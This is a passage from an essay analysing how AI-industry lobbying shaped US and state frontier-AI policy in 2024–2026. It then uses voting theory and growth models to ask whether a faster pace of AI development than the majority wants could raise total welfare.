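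Wins in safe seats are equally weak evidence, because a super PAC that backs a candidate who was going to win anyway has not changed the outcome, though it may have earned the legislator's gratitude. A count of victories can also overstate donors' success. White's *Election results*, a page of the same tracker, covers cryptocurrency and AI money together in the primaries for 88 seats. The money achieved its aim in 80 of them, or 91%, but only 72% of the dollars were on the winning side, because the donors lost some of the more expensive contests.

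In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. It worked badly as a way of choosing who sits in Congress, but we can't tell from election results whether it changed what members were willing to propose.

### A divided industry

The argument's second premise is that AI companies, as a group, gain from speed. In September 2026 leaders of several of the largest developers publicly supported slowing down the most advanced work. They faced the kind of collective action problem Olson described. A developer that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, while everyone shares the reduction in risk. Each company might therefore prefer a joint slowdown and still keep racing.

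Companies usually solve this problem by agreeing among themselves or by getting the government to impose the same rule on all of them. But Trump opposed a slowdown, which made a federal rule unlikely, and American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict supply, even if they believe the restriction is good for the public. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one.

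On 18 September, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Customers with a small stake each had therefore found a way to oppose a slowdown through the courts, where a few people can sue on behalf of many. The companies' calls for restraint had exposed them to a legal risk that lobbying for speed would not have.

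OpenAI returned to the idea on 30 November. Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and that a company show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to work with them but warned that companies could easily game this measure.

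Brockman was proposing limits on AI while being one of the largest donors to the network that campaigns for light regulation. These positions can be consistent, since someone can want a few national or industry-wide limits and dislike 50 sets of state rules. A developer also benefits from choosing its own limits before a legislature does. A company risks little by calling for restraint while Congress is passing nothing, so whether companies lobby for a binding federal limit when one has a chance of becoming law would be better evidence of their intentions.

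Callander hoped that firms in a divided industry would lobby against one another, and in 2026 some of them did. Anthropic had already supported SB 53 while trade groups opposed it. But the division did not produce a federal law, and it may have made one harder to pass because legislators heard different advice from companies that all claimed to understand the technology.

### Which explanation fits best

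The table lists the main decisions, with a rough judgement of how visible each was to voters, based on press coverage and on who took part.

| Decision | What the industry wanted | Visibility | Result | Explanation it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto of SB 1047, 2024 | Mostly a veto | High in the press, unclear among voters | Veto | Industry control |
| Senate vote on state AI laws, July 2025 | Preemption | Fairly high | Industry lost | Salience or inaction |
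| SB 53, September 2025 | Divided | Moderate | Law without power over releases | Influence over details |
| RAISE Act, December 2025 | Text close to SB 53 | Low | Slightly stricter than SB 53 | Influence over details |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Preemption | Moderate | Lawsuits, but no override of state frontier laws | Limited influence |
| Delay of EU duties | Postponement | Low | Postponement | Industry influence |
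| House and Senate bills, 2026 | Preemption, with disagreement about duties | Moderate | No law | Inaction |

Industry control is the easiest of the three to reject. The companies failed to get preemption from Congress in 2025 and again in 2026, and three states passed frontier safety bills that much of the industry had not wanted. An industry in full control would not have had to accept these outcomes. The veto of SB 1047 fits industry control best, but even then a major AI executive was on the losing side.

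Inaction best explains the federal record. No federal law that would clearly change the pace of frontier development has passed, and the side that needed a law lost each time. Inaction does not explain why the state bills were weakened or why Europe delayed, since in both cases governments acted and the companies got part of what they wanted.

The idea that companies lose influence as an issue becomes more prominent explains more of those cases, but it needs amending. SB 1047 was the most prominent AI bill of its time, and it still failed. Celebrities and researchers had made it famous, and Newsom said it had "created its own weather system", but there is little sign that many Californians would have voted against him over it. The moratorium failed when governors and other organised groups joined the opposition. Public attention seems to have hurt the companies most when it brought in opponents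 who were already organised or when an official feared losing votes, and rather little when people had only heard of the issue.

The most plausible account of 2024 to 2026 is therefore that inaction kept federal rules on frontier AI voluntary, while industry influence removed the strongest provisions from the laws that did pass. Most voters wanted compulsory review of the most capable models and federal review was still optional, so the prediction came true in the sense that matters for the argument. Lobbying probably caused only part of this gap between public opinion and policy. It played a larger part in California and New York, where governors removed tougher rules that legislatures had passed.

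These cases probably understate the industry's influence, because they include only decisions that journalists noticed. If a company persuades an official not to draft a rule, there is no decision to list in the table. California and New York are also not fully independent tests, because Hochul borrowed from SB 53, which grew out of the veto of SB 1047.

The Congress that meets in January 2027 will provide a better test of the prediction. Democrats will control both chambers, many voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centres mattered to them, and some industry leaders have asked for limits. A bill will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and then either Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. If Congress passes compulsory testing for frontier models, inaction will look like a poor explanation, and the companies' influence is likely to show in the clauses on who runs the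 tests, who counts as a large developer and which state laws survive.

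## When lobbying brings policy nearer to the best total outcome

If companies have successfully lobbied for AI policy that allows faster development than most Americans want, they have overridden the majority. They may still have raised total welfare, as the housemate with the circulation disorder did by overriding the thermostat vote. Whether they did depends on the relative positions of the majority outcome, the utilitarian optimum and the political outcome.

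### What a vote leaves out

In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), the political scientist Robert Dahl imagined a bare majority that slightly prefers one option and a minority almost as large that strongly prefers another. He thought that even people who normally accept majority rule might find it intolerable in such a case. Kendall and Carey (1968) quote the passage in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*. If 51 people would each gain 1 unit of welfare from the first option and 49 would each gain 10 from the second, a majority vote leads to a total gain of 51 units instead of 490.

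In *The Interpretation of Voting in the Allocation of Economic Resources* (1943), the economist Howard Bowen worked out when a vote gives the best result. Suppose a town votes on the size of a park and splits the cost equally. Each resident wants the park to grow until another acre is worth no more to them than their share of its cost. The median voter decides, so the park stops growing when the median resident's value for another acre equals one share. The best size for the town as a whole is where the average value equals one share. The vote therefore produces the best size if the median and the average are the same, as they are when valuations are spread evenly on both sides of the middle.

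The average and median willingness to pay often differ. Bergstrom (1981), in *When Does Majority Rule Supply Public Goods Efficiently?*, points out that Bowen's result generally fails when incomes are lopsided, even if everyone has the same tastes and pays the same tax. A few very rich residents who would pay a lot for a bigger park raise the average but not the median.

According to *Condorcet meets Bentham* (2015), in a large population whose preferences arise through certain plausible random processes, the option that beats every other in paired votes is very likely to have the highest total welfare too. The two differ consistently only if preferences follow a pattern, such as one side having more at stake, or the minority's favourite lying much further from the middle than the majority's. One would expect such a pattern in disputes where a few people gain and many are harmed.

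Someone who knew that stakes differed and wanted to maximise total welfare would typically choose a rule that gives some people more say than others, as Azrieli argues in *The Price of "One Person, One Vote"*. Azrieli defines that price as the fraction of expected welfare a society loses by insisting on equal treatment. Grüner and Tröger (2018), in *Linear voting rules*, weight the options instead of the people. They find that when voting is voluntary and costly, the best rule counts votes for one option more heavily than votes for the other and keeps a default unless the weighted total passes a threshold.

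Kendall and Carey doubted that strong feeling should win just because it is strong. They describe two couples deciding how to spend an evening. Mr Smith is tired and very much wants them to sit and chat, while the other three don't much mind what they do. Giving way to him looks fair and barely inconveniences the others. But Kendall and Carey refused to turn that into a general rule, and they doubted that polls asking people how strongly they agree measure intensity in a way that is useful for politics.

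A stake here means a change in welfare, not a feeling, which answers part of their objection. Someone can be furious about a policy that will barely affect them, or indifferent, because they haven't heard of it, to one that will make them lose their job. So neither the loudness of a campaign nor a poll answer of "strongly agree" reliably measures stakes.

### Whether turnout makes up the difference

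People who care more about an election are more likely to vote in it, which gives intensity some influence. Krishna and Morgan (2012), in a draft of *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, proved that under some conditions it has exactly the right amount. Voting costs each person in their model something, such as an hour's work, and the cost varies at random from almost nothing upwards. A person votes if

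value of winning × chance that one vote decides the result > cost of voting

In a large election, the chance that one vote decides the result is tiny, so only people for whom voting takes very little effort bother. Someone with nine times as much at stake is about nine times as likely to find voting worthwhile. Suppose 90% of the electorate prefers one candidate, and the other 10% prefers the rival and has more than nine times as much at stake per person. The minority then votes at more than nine times the majority's rate, and its candidate almost certainly wins.

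Supporters of a candidate who is behind have an extra reason to vote, because their votes are more likely to make or break a tie. This narrows the winning margin without reversing the result. If the side with the smaller total stake were ahead, its opponents would have more to gain and their votes would be more likely to matter, so they would cast more votes and would not be behind. In one of Krishna and Morgan's examples, nobody knows how opinion divides, the two sides are equally large on average, and one has four times the stake. The side with more at stake votes only about twice as often, but that is enough to put it ahead on average.

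Among the voting rules they compared, only a simple majority has this property. If one option needs two-thirds of the vote to win, the result maximises a sum in which the welfare of people who prefer the default counts four times as much as everyone else's. Four is the square of the two-to-one ratio of votes required. By the same formula, a 60% threshold gives the default's supporters a weight of 2.25. That figure doesn't carry over to the US Senate's 60-vote requirement, because the Senate rule binds 100 legislators and not a large electorate.

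Krishna and Morgan's published version (2015) sets out the conditions for its result, which concern how voters' stakes, voting costs and the size of the electorate vary. It also gives cases outside those conditions in which the utilitarian option loses. Eguia and Xefteris, in *Implementation by vote-buying mechanisms*, add that the result fails if the lowest possible voting cost is above zero.

A larger difficulty is that few people vote to swing the result. Kaplow and Kominers (2020), in *On the Representativeness of Voter Turnout*, collect estimates of the chance that one vote decides an American election. The chance was about 1 in 60 million in the 2008 presidential race, and has been roughly 1 in 89,000 in U.S. House elections and 1 in 15,000 in state legislative races. If that chance drove turnout, state and local elections would attract more voters than presidential ones, but they attract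 fewer.

Most people who vote must therefore have another reason, such as a sense of duty. Once millions vote for such reasons, the few who vote only because they might decide the result hardly affect the total, and the result depends on who feels the duty. Kaplow and Kominers prove that if the urge to vote and the burden of voting are unrelated to people's views, the voters represent the whole population however few turn out. The majority outcome is then the same as if everyone had voted, regardless of how much each person has at stake. If the urge is related to people's views, turnout can shift the result in any direction.

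Krishna and Morgan's result could still hold for a different reason, if people with more at stake also feel a stronger duty to vote. This seems likely to some degree. But an American with a great deal at stake in AI policy cannot vote on it separately, and has to choose a member of Congress based on everything that member stands for. Elections probably give some weight to people's stakes in AI policy, but much less than a utilitarian would want.

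### What lobbying measures

Lobbying lets people show how much they care, since they can spend more on the issues that matter more to them. Eguia and Xefteris modelled any contest of this kind, whether people compete by donating, campaigning or lobbying. Each person picks how much effort to put behind one of two options, and the option with more effort behind it is likelier to win. They proved that in a large society, the winner is almost certain to be the option whose supporters have the larger sum of

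(willingness to pay)^(1 ÷ α)

where α, as in Esteban and Ray's contest, measures how steeply the cost of extra effort rises.

When α is 1, people count in proportion to what they would pay. When α is very high, extra effort gets harder so quickly that everyone does about the same amount, and the contest gives the same result as a majority vote. When α is close to zero, only the people willing to pay most have any influence. In one of Eguia and Xefteris's examples, a quarter of the population would each pay 10 for their preferred option, and the rest would each pay 1 for theirs. The quarter has more than three times as much at stake in total, but it wins only if α is below about 2.1. This kind of contest can therefore give large stakes either too little weight or too much.

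Willingness to pay also depends on wealth, because it equals a person's stake divided by how much a dollar matters to them, and a dollar matters less to the rich. In 2019 an American household at the 20th percentile of income had about $28,000, and one at the 80th had about $142,000. Eguia and Xefteris calculate that if the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to income, the richer household would have about five times the poorer one's influence when α is 1, and 1.7 times when α is 3, even if their stakes were identical. A utilitarian would count differences in stakes and ignore differences in income, but lobbyists' budgets reflect both.

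A designer who controls the voting rules can get closer to the best total outcome. If one vote costs 1 unit, two cost 4 and three cost 9, then α is 1 and people vote in proportion to their willingness to pay. In May 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used a method like this to choose among proposals for more than $40 million of spending. Eguia and Xefteris note that charging each person according to their wealth would, in theory, remove the advantage of the rich, though they don't expect that to be practical everywhere.

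Nobody designed lobbying on AI, and it differs from their model in one important way. Like Esteban and Ray, they assume that everyone makes a little effort, whereas Olson's unorganised citizens make none. Organisation weight, or how much more an organised person's welfare counts in policy, covers this difference in effort as well as differences in money and access.

### The condition for a gain

As with the thermostat, suppose that a pace *x* costs a person with preferred pace *p* and stake *s* an amount *s* × (*x* − *p*)², so that the utilitarian optimum, *o*, is the stake-weighted average of the preferred paces. If *S* is the sum of all the stakes, then

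total loss at *x* = *S* × (*x* − *o*)² + total loss at *o*

We can check this by writing each person's distance from policy as (*x* − *o*) + (*o* − *p*), squaring it, and multiplying by their stake *s*. Besides the two squared terms, this gives a cross term for each person, 2 × *s* × (*x* − *o*) × (*o* − *p*). The cross terms add up to zero across the population because *o* is the stake-weighted average of *p*, so the stake-weighted distances on either side of it balance.

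The loss at *o* exists because no single pace can suit everyone. Only the first part of the total loss depends on policy, and it grows with the distance from the optimum in either direction. So of any two paces, the one nearer the optimum gives higher total welfare.

Let *m* be the majority outcome, which is the median preferred pace, and let politics deliver something faster. The political outcome *x* is better than the majority outcome if

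*x* − *o* < *o* − *m*

Pressure for speed raises total welfare if the majority wants a slower pace than the optimum and the resulting policy overshoots the optimum by less than the majority's preferred pace falls short of it. When the majority's preferred pace is already at the optimum or faster, any push towards speed does harm. The same reasoning applies in reverse to campaigners who push for a slower pace than the majority wants.

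Lobbying that moves policy from the majority outcome toward the optimum is increasingly beneficial until policy reaches the optimum. If policy moves further, the benefit shrinks, and it disappears when policy is as far beyond the optimum as the majority outcome was short of it.

### A worked example

The AP-NORC poll of September 2026 gives a rough distribution of opinion. Without the 1% who gave no answer, its respondents can be represented as 99 people: 64 who say "too fast", 27 who say "about right" and 8 who say "too slow".

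The poll does not record what pace each person would like, so the positions here are invented. On a scale from 0 (a complete halt) to 100 (unrestrained development with public support), the 64 people are at 30, the 27 are at 50, which represents the present pace, and the 8 are at 80. Everyone has a stake of 1.

The median person is the 50th of the 99, who is at 30, so the majority outcome is 30. The optimum is the average:

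(64 × 30 + 27 × 50 + 8 × 80) ÷ 99 = 39.5

A majority vote therefore sets the pace at 30, which is 9.5 points slower than the best one. The 64 people who want that pace lose nothing, while the other 35 are 20 or 50 points from the pace they want.

Now suppose that the 8 people at 80 are organised, with an organisation weight of *w*, and that the government maximises the weighted sum of welfare, as in Grossman and Helpman's model. Policy is then

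(3,270 + 640 × *w*) ÷ (91 + 8 × *w*)

The last column of the table gives the average loss per person on top of the loss at the optimum, which is 221.

| How the pace is set | Pace | Distance from the optimum | Extra loss per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 30 | 9.5 | 90 |
| Politics, organisation weight 1 | 39.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Politics, organisation weight 3 | 45.1 | 5.6 | 32 |
| Politics, organisation weight 4.8 | 49.0 | 9.5 | 90 |
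| Politics, organisation weight 10 | 56.5 | 17 | 291 |

With a weight of 3, the 8 people get a faster pace than the optimum, but the population loses about a third as much as it would under a majority vote. With a weight of 10, it loses more than three times as much as under a majority vote. The losses from lobbying and from a majority vote are equal at a weight of about 4.8.

That break-even weight corresponds to an *a* of about 0.26, where *a* is how much the government values a dollar of public welfare compared with a dollar of contributions. A government with a higher *a* would do better than a majority vote in this example. The American estimates of *a* from trade policy are near 50, far above the break-even point, though they may be a poor guide to AI.

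The good results come partly from the model's assumptions and not from lobbying. Grossman and Helpman's government cares about total welfare, so it would choose the optimum without lobbying, and lobbying can only make the outcome worse. If politicians cared only about winning votes, they would start from 30, and lobbyists could move them by up to 19 points before the outcome became worse than the vote. Lobbying improves policy only in this second case, where it gives politicians information about stakes they would otherwise ignore. Real politicians presumably fall somewhere in between.

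### How much depends on the invented numbers

This result depends on what pace the 64 people want. Suppose 32 of them want a pace of 10 and the other 32 want 30. The poll answers and the majority outcome of 30 would not change, but the optimum would fall to 33.0 and the break-even weight to about 1.9. An organisation weight of 3 would then put policy at 39.6, more than twice as far from the optimum as the majority outcome.

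If the 32 wanted a complete halt, the optimum would be 29.8, slightly slower than the majority outcome, and pressure for speed could not improve on the vote. A poll that asks only whether AI is moving too fast would get the same answers from these populations. To judge the effect of lobbying, we most need to know how much slower the people who say "too fast" want AI to go, and pollsters have not asked them.

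A small change in what people want can also reverse which outcome is better. In the original example, the present pace of 50 is slightly worse than the majority outcome, at 10.5 points from the optimum against 9.5. If the 64 people wanted 34 instead of 30, the present pace would be slightly better than the majority outcome.

An opposing lobby can also move policy closer to the optimum. Suppose the 8 people at 80 have an organisation weight of 10, and 8 of the 64 people at 30 organise equally well. Policy drops from 56.5 to 48.7, which is slightly closer to the optimum than the result of the vote. The new lobby wants a pace slower than the optimum, but it improves the outcome because it offsets a stronger pull towards a faster pace. This is a limited version of Grossman and Helpman's finding that lobbying leads to the best total outcome when everybody belongs to a lobby.

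Equal stakes are the most convenient assumption here, but also the least likely to be true. If the 8 people had a stake of 3 each and no special influence, the formula would give the same 45.1 as before, but 45.1 would now be the optimum. Influence and stake enter the sum in the same way, so we can't tell from the policy alone whether the 8 had the influence their stakes justified or three times as much. Lobbying distorts policy to the extent that influence differs from stake.

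### Losses that grow at a steady rate

If a person's loss rises with the square of the distance from their preferred policy, the second ten points of distance add three times as much loss as the first ten. The economist Joey McMurray, citing work by Davis and Hinich from 1968, notes that if losses instead rise in proportion to distance, total welfare is highest at the median. When stakes are equal, the majority outcome is then already the optimum.

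In the worked example, if each person loses 1 unit for every point of distance, the total loss is 940 units at 30, about 1,215 at 39.5 and about 1,379 at 45.1. Moving from 30 to 31 adds one unit to the loss of each of 64 people and removes one unit from the loss of each of the other 35, so even the first step towards speed raises the total. With squared losses, the same step adds almost nothing to the losses of the 64, because they start at their favourite pace, and greatly reduces the losses of the people far away.

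The argument that a vote on AI would choose too slow a pace therefore depends partly on how people's losses grow as the pace moves away from the one they prefer, and nobody has measured this. Even if losses grow steadily, the vote can still miss the optimum when stakes are unequal. The optimum is the pace that divides the total stake in half, so a minority with more than half of the total stake would outweigh everyone else. If the 8 people at 80 each had a stake of 12, for instance, their combined 96 would exceed the 91 held by the others, and the optimum would be 80.

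### More than one scale

The median voter's favourite beats every alternative only when the options lie on a single scale. One voter might want fewer data centres but quicker approval of medical AI, and another the reverse. When policies differ in more than one way, there may be no "majority outcome" that beats every alternative in a majority vote.

*Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) shows that, under certain conditions on how preferences vary, no alternative can beat the average voter's favourite policy if a challenger needs 64% of the vote. That policy also gives the best total outcome if voters have equal stakes and their losses grow with the square of the distance from their preferred policy. A high threshold for changing existing policy might therefore preserve a good policy, but it would not help reach one. American AI law started with almost no federal rules,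 which is unlikely to be the average voter's favourite.

Adding up welfare also assumes that one person's loss is comparable with another's. In addition, people may misjudge which pace of AI development is good for them. Kaplow and Kominers point out that voters aren't equally well informed and that campaigns can manipulate what they want. If people do misjudge, the optimum should be based on the pace that would actually serve each person best, and both the vote and the lobbying may reflect mistaken preferences.

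### When the nearer pace does more harm

Distance from the optimum is a good guide to welfare only if going too fast by some amount does as much harm as going too slow by the same amount. This may not hold for AI, because some accidents cannot be undone, whereas a company can usually release a delayed model later. But delay can also cause irreversible harm, such as when a patient dies before a treatment arrives.

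Suppose the optimum in the worked example stays at 39.5, but the extra loss on the fast side is three times what the squared distance implies. The majority outcome of 30 still adds 90 units of loss per person relative to the optimum. The pace of 45.1, which politics produces with an organisation weight of 3, now adds about 95. The population is therefore slightly worse off at 45.1 than with the vote, even though 45.1 is nearer to the optimum (5.6 points away instead of 9.5).

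In general, if an error on the fast side costs *k* times as much as an equal error on the slow side, the political outcome is better than the vote only when

*x* − *o* < (*o* − *m*) ÷ √*k*

When *k* is 3, politics can overshoot by only about 5.5 points. The limit is higher if delay is the worse error. When *k* is one quarter, politics can overshoot by 19 points, and even the pace of 56.5 that results from an organisation weight of 10 would be better than the majority's choice.

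## Is AI policy nearer to the best pace than a majority vote would be?

A majority of Americans would probably vote for compulsory safety testing of the most capable AI models, which would slow development somewhat. Policymakers have so far left testing voluntary and let companies set a faster pace. If the best pace is nearer to the companies' pace than to the one a majority would choose, current policy serves total welfare better than the vote would. Nobody has measured the best pace, but economists and philosophers have modelled the trade-off between the gains from AI and the risk of catastrophe, and their models show which facts and values would put the best pace nearer to one or the other.

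### Why the faster pace might be better

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes the fullest case that delay is itself dangerous in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. He compares building it to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

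Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average, and successful AI would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which means a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it now has a chance *x* of killing everyone, the launch raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

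These limits come from comparing AI now with no AI ever. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the danger, the best delay is often zero if the initial risk is low, and otherwise usually a few months or years. He favours fast development until a superintelligent system is ready, then a short pause before releasing it, because he expects researchers to learn most about its safety once they can study the real system. American policy allows fast development, but no federal agency can order the pause, and the governors of California and New York removed provisions that could have held back an unsafe model.

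Bostrom argues in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* that people who are old, sick or poor should prefer earlier AI, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. This matters for voting because a dying patient has a great deal at stake but only one vote. Yet in YouGov's May poll, people aged 65 and over were more likely than young adults to say AI was moving too fast. Some of them may misjudge their interests, as Bostrom allows. Others may doubt that the cures will come, or care more about their grandchildren than about living longer. A commenter in an online discussion of the paper objected that counting years of life leaves out much of what people want, such as happy children and a world that doesn't end.

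The majority may also be wrong about the danger. In an October 2025 YouGov poll cited in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, 53% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would someday "destroy humanity". If the true chance is tiny, many people want to slow AI because of a mistaken belief, and slowing it would reduce welfare.

Experts can't confirm that the risk of an AI catastrophe is tiny. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) collects estimates that run from below 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) through 0.38% (a group of skilled forecasters) and 50% (Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field) to above 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development). In the survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks,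 but 43% also agreed that people generally overstate them. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement that people overstate the risks averaged 1.57 among AI safety researchers and above 3 among academics and engineers. The public's fear therefore falls within the range of expert opinion, and only someone who trusts the lower estimates can say that the majority exaggerates.

An American slowdown might also move development elsewhere. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan uses the judgement of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) calculates that a leader could pause alone for about 12 months before the follower overtook it, but this is weak confirmation because the calculation assumes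 that catching up takes 12 months.

Bostrom also warns that a pause could push work into military programmes, or let computing power build up so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. These are good arguments against a long halt by one country, but much weaker ones against a few weeks or months of testing, which is closer to what the median voter seems to want.

### Why it might be worse

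Companies' eagerness for speed is poor evidence that speed raises total welfare, because their profits include money that other people lose. If an early release earned a company $10 billion, but $7 billion of that came from customers it took from rivals and wages its clients stopped paying, total income would rise by only $3 billion. The company would still lobby as if the gain were $10 billion. Profits can also understate the benefits, since customers keep much of the gain when prices fall quickly, so companies may lobby too little for some releases.

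Lobbying also gives too much weight to the stakes of the rich, because stakes count in dollars. The size of this bias depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value as a person gets richer. When it is 1 (log utility), each doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so a dollar is worth a hundred times as much to someone who spends $40,000 a year as to someone who spends $4 million. When it is 2, the dollar is worth 10,000 times as much.

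Companies also count only part of a catastrophe's cost. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most mental tasks. A planner who cared about both of them would release it only if the prize were larger than

(*I* + 2 × (1 − π) × *D*) ÷ π

where *I* is the cost of deployment, π is the chance that it goes safely, and *D* is what each rival loses if it doesn't. A rival who ignored the other's ruin would leave out the 2. If *I* is 10, *D* is 100 and π is 0.9, the planner needs a prize of 33 and the selfish rival needs only 22. Any prize in between would tempt the rival to do something that harms the pair. A real catastrophe could kill billions of people, so the gap between the two thresholds would be much wider.

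*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should, so the people who run AI companies may take too much risk even though they would die in such a catastrophe too. Competition makes this worse. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that once there are more than a certain number of firms, all of them race even though each would expect reaching AGI to leave it worse off. They also find that splitting the same resources among more firms increases both speed and risk, which is a drawback of Callander's proposal to keep the industry divided.

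Growiec and Prettner suspect that the leaders who will decide whether to deploy AI that could cause a catastrophe are unusually willing to take risks. Altman, Amodei and Musk have mentioned chances of catastrophe of roughly 10% to 25% while continuing to build AI. But some of them may think that stopping alone would achieve nothing, so continuing to build doesn't prove that they would accept the same risk on humanity's behalf.

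Speed is also dangerous when nobody can undo a mistake. Suppose a new system has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case it adds 200 units of welfare, 10 of them in the first year. It has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case it reduces welfare by 500. Releasing it now is worth 130 on average (0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 500). If waiting a year would reveal whether it is dangerous, waiting is worth 171 (0.9 × 190), because nobody would release the dangerous version. But if people could undo the harm with a total loss of only 20, releasing it now would be worth 178, which is more than waiting.

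Waiting helps only if people learn something or make the system safer in the meantime. If they learned nothing during the year in this example, waiting would be worth 121, less than releasing the system now. The economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish what people learn as time passes from what they learn by using a technology more widely. If Callander is right that officials learn mostly from use, they would learn less during a pause in release, though laboratory work might still show whether a system escapes its developers' control.

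### People who live with AI but have no vote

In the worked example with 99 people, the majority outcome is 30, the optimum is 39.5 and the present pace is 50. These 99 stand for Americans, but people outside the United States and people not yet born also live with the results. Suppose there are 200 of them, and a pace of 10, close to a halt, would suit each of them best. The optimum becomes

(3,910 + 200 × 10) ÷ 299 = 19.8

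The majority's pace of 30 is now about 10 points too fast, and any push towards speed makes things worse. At the present pace, the extra loss per person is nearly nine times what it is at 30. Even with 47 of these people instead of 200, the optimum would be exactly 30, and lobbying for speed could not improve on the vote.

The opposite result is even easier to get. If the people without a vote would do best at 80, including just two of them would put the optimum nearer to the present pace than to the majority's. The result therefore depends on what is good for non-voters, which is harder to find out than what is good for voters.

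More than 20 people live outside the United States for each person in it, so 200 is a cautious number. But Gallup found that optimism about AI outweighs concern across 37 countries, so foreigners are unlikely to want 10 on average. What would be best for them is a separate question. Someone in Kenya or Peru would be in as much danger as an American from a catastrophe that killed everyone, and might receive the benefits later or in smaller amounts. Bostrom notes that citizens of the country that leads in AI might gain more than others. But any gains that did reach poor countries would matter more there than in rich ones.

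Future people can't answer polls. Bostrom's case for speed counts only people alive today, though he mentions his 2003 finding that even very long delays could be best if they reduced the risk of extinction and possible future generations also counted. Someone can therefore accept all his arithmetic and still want AI to slow down, because they care about people who might never be born.

### What growth models imply about the optimum

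In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how long a society should use an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. The answer depends on how much a year of life is worth. Americans typically value one at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year.

Another year of AI brings a gain worth 10% of consumption and a 1% chance of losing life. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the expected loss is 6%, so society should use the AI. As people get richer, however, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. Society should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

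With log utility, people reach that point only after 40 years, when consumption is about 55 times its starting level and they have taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the cost starts at 12% of consumption, which is more than the gain, so society should never use the AI. If the annual risk is 1% but risk aversion is 2, society should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up by 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%.

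The change is so large because log utility has no upper limit, and utility with a risk aversion above 1 does. With a risk aversion of 2, Jones's formula for the welfare of one year of life is

7 − (1 ÷ *c*)

where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. Life today is therefore worth 6, and life with infinite wealth is worth 7. Risking 6 to get 7 makes sense only if the chance of losing is below one in seven, or about 14%. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would supply much of the same improvement without AI, which cuts the acceptable risk in half, to about 7%. In other words, once people are comfortable, more money adds little, and they have more to lose by dying.

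The table shows the largest one-off risk of extinction that a planner who maximised total welfare would accept in exchange for AI. The figures from Growiec and Prettner assume that people discount the future by 3% a year.

| Risk aversion | Jones, 10% growth | Jones, 10% growth and death rates halved | Growiec and Prettner, 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 45% |
| 1.5 | not calculated | not calculated | 0.28% |
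| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | not calculated |

A planner is much more willing to risk an AI catastrophe if AI would also improve medicine. Jones explains that a lower chance of dying from cancer directly offsets a higher chance of dying in a catastrophe, while extra wealth is worth less as people get richer. Whether AI brings cures may therefore matter more than how rich it makes people. That supports Bostrom's side of the argument, but only if the cures depend on the dangerous kind of AI. If narrower systems could find them, people could have most of the benefit without the risk.

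Growiec and Prettner regard a risk aversion above 1 as realistic and conclude that, in nearly all scenarios, a planner would probably avoid AI that could replace all human labour unless it were almost completely safe. At a risk aversion of 2, they accept only a tiny fraction of the risk that Jones accepts, even though they assume faster growth.

Most of this difference comes from the value of being alive in each model. Growiec and Prettner assume that life has no value when consumption falls to subsistence. Their published limits fit their formula only if today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level, a number that looks like an annual income in dollars. At a risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. Jones uses six, which he derives from the roughly $10 million value that economists typically put on an American life. Replacing 430 with six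 in Growiec and Prettner's formula, with nothing else changed, raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

Their conclusion that AI must be almost completely safe therefore depends on an extreme value of life. Sixteen percent is still below some experts' estimates of the risk and within the range that Altman, Amodei and Musk have mentioned. A planner would refuse if they believed Hinton's estimate but go ahead if they believed the forecasters' 0.38%.

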